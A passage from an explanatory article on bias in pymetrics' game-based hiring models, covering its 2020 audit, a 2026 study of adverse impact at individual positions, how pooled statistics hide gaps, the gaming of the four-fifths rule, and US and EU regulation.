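With about 2,000 people in each racial group and selection rates near 50%, the test set was large enough that chance typically moves the impact ratio by only about 0.03. But even with equal group sizes, the Black players in the test set may not resemble the Black people who will apply for a particular job.

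The company also said that it rechecked released models every year on real applicants and replaced any that failed.

### The 2020 audit

*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* describes an audit of this procedure by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues at Northeastern University in the summer of 2020. The company paid for the audit through a grant to the university, and the auditors received all the money before they delivered their findings. They published the contract and budget, and did not tell pymetrics in advance which tests they would run. They could publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, which also describes the audit, has eight authors, including four pymetrics employees. According to a footnote, the employees did not alter the audit's methods or results.

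The auditors read the source code and the records of seven completed projects, and had the full data for one of them. The code calculated the impact ratio correctly, and the models did not use race or sex as inputs.

They then tried to defeat the test by posing as a dishonest employer, who might send data only from white men, or have one person play the games 50 times and present the results as coming from 50 employees. None of the attacks produced a biased model that passed. Either the software found no acceptable model, or it found one that met the four-fifths rule despite the manipulated data.

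Nothing in pymetrics' software prevented a careless or dishonest data scientist from releasing an untested model. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions, which a second data scientist reviewed. The auditors considered this a reasonable safeguard.

Black players had more missing data than other groups, and pymetrics filled missing values with the median for all players, which could have distorted the bias test. The auditors repeated the test with six other ways of filling in the missing values. The model they examined still met the four-fifths rule at every cutoff up to the 80th percentile.

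Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed on the points they had agreed to examine. They had accepted the four-fifths rule as the standard and agreed not to test combinations of race and sex. They did not check whether the games predict performance at work, how the company tested models customised for particular employers, or how it carried out its yearly rechecks. They also warned that the test set might not resemble each job's applicants. They were somewhat reassured because the company's past players came from 191 countries and its models covered 16 of 23 major occupational groups.

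### Results for real applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the models' recommendations for 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data and could ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but could not veto their findings. On average, a model recommended 58% of the applicants for a position. The average position attracted about 2,400 applications, so people at the employer were unlikely to consider the rest.

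The researchers looked for what US agencies call adverse impact. They counted a position as showing it if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Impact ratio, all positions pooled | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1 |
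| Positions with enough data to test | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 47 | 82 | 6 | 4 |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The pooled results easily meet the four-fifths rule, but the model had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62% of the positions with enough data, and on Asian applicants in 5.32%. These positions attracted many applications, so about a quarter of all applications from Black people went to a position where the model put them at a substantial disadvantage.

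If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have succeeded at this stage, an average gap of 29 percentage points. The average gap for Asian applicants was 25 points.

After the correction, chance can explain only a few of the 82 positions. Without the correction, the count would have been 136. The study probably also missed some gaps. A position with 30 Black applicants and many white ones would need a gap of about 18 percentage points to be significant even before correction, but a gap of 12 can be enough to break the four-fifths rule. More than half of the 1,746 positions had too little data on Black applicants to test.

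The models did better on sex, with adverse impact on women in only 17 positions and on men in one. Results for combinations of race and sex, which the auditors had agreed to leave out, looked worse than those for either alone. About 44% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. Part of the increase may come from the method. The researchers compared each combination with the group that had the highest selection rate, and with more groups, that rate is more likely to be high by chance.

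Adverse impact isn't proof of illegal discrimination. The researchers could not tell how well the models predicted performance, whether a less harmful method would have served the employers equally well, or whom the employers eventually hired. Some of the positions were also outside the United States.

### Rejection by every employer

Bommasani and colleagues also examined what happens when one company screens applicants for many employers. Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% for all four. At the average rejection rate of 42%, that figure would have been about 3% if the decisions had been unrelated. An applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days, so someone whose play the models scored poorly could not easily start over with another employer.

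The researchers compared this with the made-up applications that Kline, Rose and Walters sent to large US companies, and found that those rejections were no more clustered than chance would predict. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kline and colleagues made their fictional applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak applicant may be rejected everywhere even if every employer decides independently. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate measure of applicants' quality. This limits what they can conclude about repeated rejection, but does not affect their measurement of the racial gaps.

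### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose a company uses one model to screen applicants for a warehouse job and another for a finance job. The warehouse model treats racial groups alike, while the finance model strongly favours white applicants.

| | Warehouse | Finance | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants recommended | 560 of 800 (70%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 620 of 1,000 (62%) |
| White applicants recommended | 140 of 200 (70%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) |
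| Impact ratio for Black applicants | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

In the pooled figures, Black applicants even appear to have an advantage, because most of them applied for the warehouse job, which accepts a larger share of all applicants. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out when jobs are pooled. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

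Grouping positions by broad occupation was not enough to reveal the problem in the real data. When Bommasani and colleagues averaged the results within each group, the impact ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published pooled results showing no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US law. But the US guidelines apply to each job separately, and so did the company's own written procedure. Wilson and colleagues quote its instructions to select the data for one position and location, calculate the impact ratios, and repeat this for every other combination.

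Pooling therefore explains why the published results looked good, but not how the models passed before release, because pymetrics had tested each model separately.

### Why models that passed could still be biased in use

The cause of the gaps is unknown. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, said in Smith's *Q&A* (2026) that the study contains no causal evidence. Several explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true.

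When a hiring model passes a bias test before use but fails one afterward, the most likely reason is that the applicants differed from the people in the test set. Raghavan and Kim point out that a model passes the four-fifths rule only on a particular set of data, not in general. Suppose a model recommends 70% of people who play its assessment games cautiously and 30% of everyone else. In the test set, 50% of white players and 45% of Black players are cautious, so the selection rates are 50% and 48%, and the model passes with a ratio of 0.96. Among applicants for a job at a bank, 80% of the white people and 35% of the Black people are cautious, so the rates are 62% and 44%, and the same model fails with a ratio of 0.71.

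Reusing models would make such a mismatch more likely. The outcome data contain 555 models for 1,746 positions, and different employers shared 42 of the models. A model that suited the applicants for one job could be used on quite different applicants for another. Raghavan and Kim argue that a model selecting groups equally in New York may not do so in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later.

Game play may also contain proxies for race. Wilson and colleagues found evidence of this in the 2020 audit. They compared features between pairs of racial groups, and 18% of the comparisons showed a significant difference by one statistical test and 33% by another. Bana also suspects proxies, and mentions a friend's remark that taking risks may feel very different to someone living at the poverty line. She adds that the models learned from employers' existing staff, who may not have been very diverse.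 Proxies could explain where a gap came from, but not why the test before release missed it, because that test should have caught the effect of any proxy that worked the same way in the test set as among applicants.

Missing race data could have affected the later measurement. About 60% of applicants have no recorded race, although pymetrics told the auditors that more than 75% of players answer its survey. One reason may be that employers decide whether the company can ask. In that case, race data would be missing for whole positions, which could change the share of positions with adverse impact but not the measured gap at any one position. If individual applicants chose not to answer, the measured gaps could be too large or too small. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected applications because of the missing data.

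Some of the models may also have been outside the audited process because pymetrics built them before 2020 or customised them for an employer. The yearly rechecks should still have found many of the gaps, especially for positions with thousands of applicants. The study does not show how often the company ran these checks or what it did about the results.

Pymetrics should be able to narrow down the causes by running each of the 82 positions' models on its original test set and on the real applicants, because the models always give the same score for the same game play. If a model passed on the first and failed on the second, the likely reason would be a difference between the two groups. If it failed on both, the problem would be in how the model was tested or released. Bommasani and colleagues did something similar for another purpose when they had pymetrics score 939 applicants on 495 models.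 But if the racial makeup of those applicants matched the full data, only about 34 of them would have been Black, too few for a reliable comparison.

The data agreement allowed pymetrics to start fixing any problems before publication and to have its efforts described in the paper, but the paper describes none. In *Understanding Your Assessment*, a public summary of its audits, pymetrics says that the firm BABL AI audits its assessment for bias every year, as New York City law requires, and that this ensures its tools are "legally compliant". The summary does not address the gaps at individual positions.

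### When the four-fifths rule becomes a target

Investigators originally used the four-fifths rule to examine decisions employers had already made, but companies like pymetrics use it to decide which model to build. They have a strong reason to, because under the 1978 guidelines an employer whose hiring test has no adverse impact does not have to show that the test is valid. Validation is expensive, and passing the four-fifths rule also makes it harder for a rejected applicant to start a lawsuit.

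Raghavan and Kim warn that developers may then aim to pass the test instead of finding out why groups get different results. A model that chose applicants at random would pass but be useless. A developer could also improve the result by changing the test data. Suppose a model recommends 55% of the white people in a test set and 40% of the 1,000 Black people, a ratio of 0.73. The developer adds 200 Black people with strong records, and the model recommends 180 of them. The selection rate for Black people rises to 48% and the ratio to 0.88, but the model will treat applicants exactly as before.

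There is no evidence that pymetrics did this, but the auditors could not have ruled it out. In designing their attacks, they assumed that the employer was dishonest and that pymetrics was acting in good faith.

Even when done in good faith, a search for a less biased model can make the result look less biased than it is. The software at pymetrics used the same test set to guide its choice of features and to decide whether the final model passed. Suppose a model's true impact ratio is 0.77. With 2,000 people in each group, it has about a 15% chance of scoring 0.8 or more by luck. If the software tried ten such models and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. The real chance would be lower, because models that share features tend to pass or fail together. This effect could let through models slightly below the limit, but it could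 hardly account for gaps of 29 points. A developer can avoid the problem by checking the final model on a second test set that the search never uses.

Several models can be almost equally accurate but treat groups very differently, and having to meet the four-fifths rule gives a developer a reason to look for the least harmful one. Comparing selection rates also works when the recorded outcomes are biased, which matters here because the models were trained on employers' opinions of who their best staff were.

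Raghavan and Kim would therefore keep the comparison but add other checks before release. Developers would report the model's accuracy for each group, and whether people with the same score later perform equally well regardless of group. Developers would also document how they chose their data. Raghavan and Kim say that passing the test should not protect a company from later legal challenges, because this protection would give it even more reason to manipulate the test.

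### What the law requires

US federal law does not generally require employers to test a hiring model for bias before they use it, but the risk of disparate-impact lawsuits gives them a reason to. The federal government is now less likely to bring such cases itself, because a 2025 executive order told agencies to give them low priority. Bommasani and colleagues say the order's effect on future policy is unclear.

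New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that replaces or substantially assists an employer's decisions about hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

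The city's guidance also permits the kind of pooling that hid the gaps in the pymetrics data. In its example, a vendor gives an auditor records from several employers, and the auditor appears to combine them into one set of ratios. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators require a separate calculation for each position. If small employers have too few applicants for that, an auditor could publish both the pooled ratios and separate ratios for every position with enough data.

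Few employers seem to publish audits. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. This doesn't prove that the others broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered, and outsiders usually can't check. New York City's enforcement agency looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the New York State Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies for *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), they found at least 17 possible cases.

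Software that selects job applicants is high-risk under the European Union's AI Act. Its developer must examine the training and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. The data must sufficiently represent the people on whom the system will be used, and take account of the place and setting of its use. This requirement addresses the weakness that Wilson and colleagues noticed in the pymetrics test set. Developers must also test the system before release against measures they chose in advance, and monitor it afterwards. The Act does not set a numerical limit like the four-fifths rule.

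These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. European standards bodies are drafting prEN 18283, a standard for measuring and managing bias in AI systems. If the European Commission adopts the final version for use under the Act, regulators will presume that a developer who follows it meets the requirements it covers.
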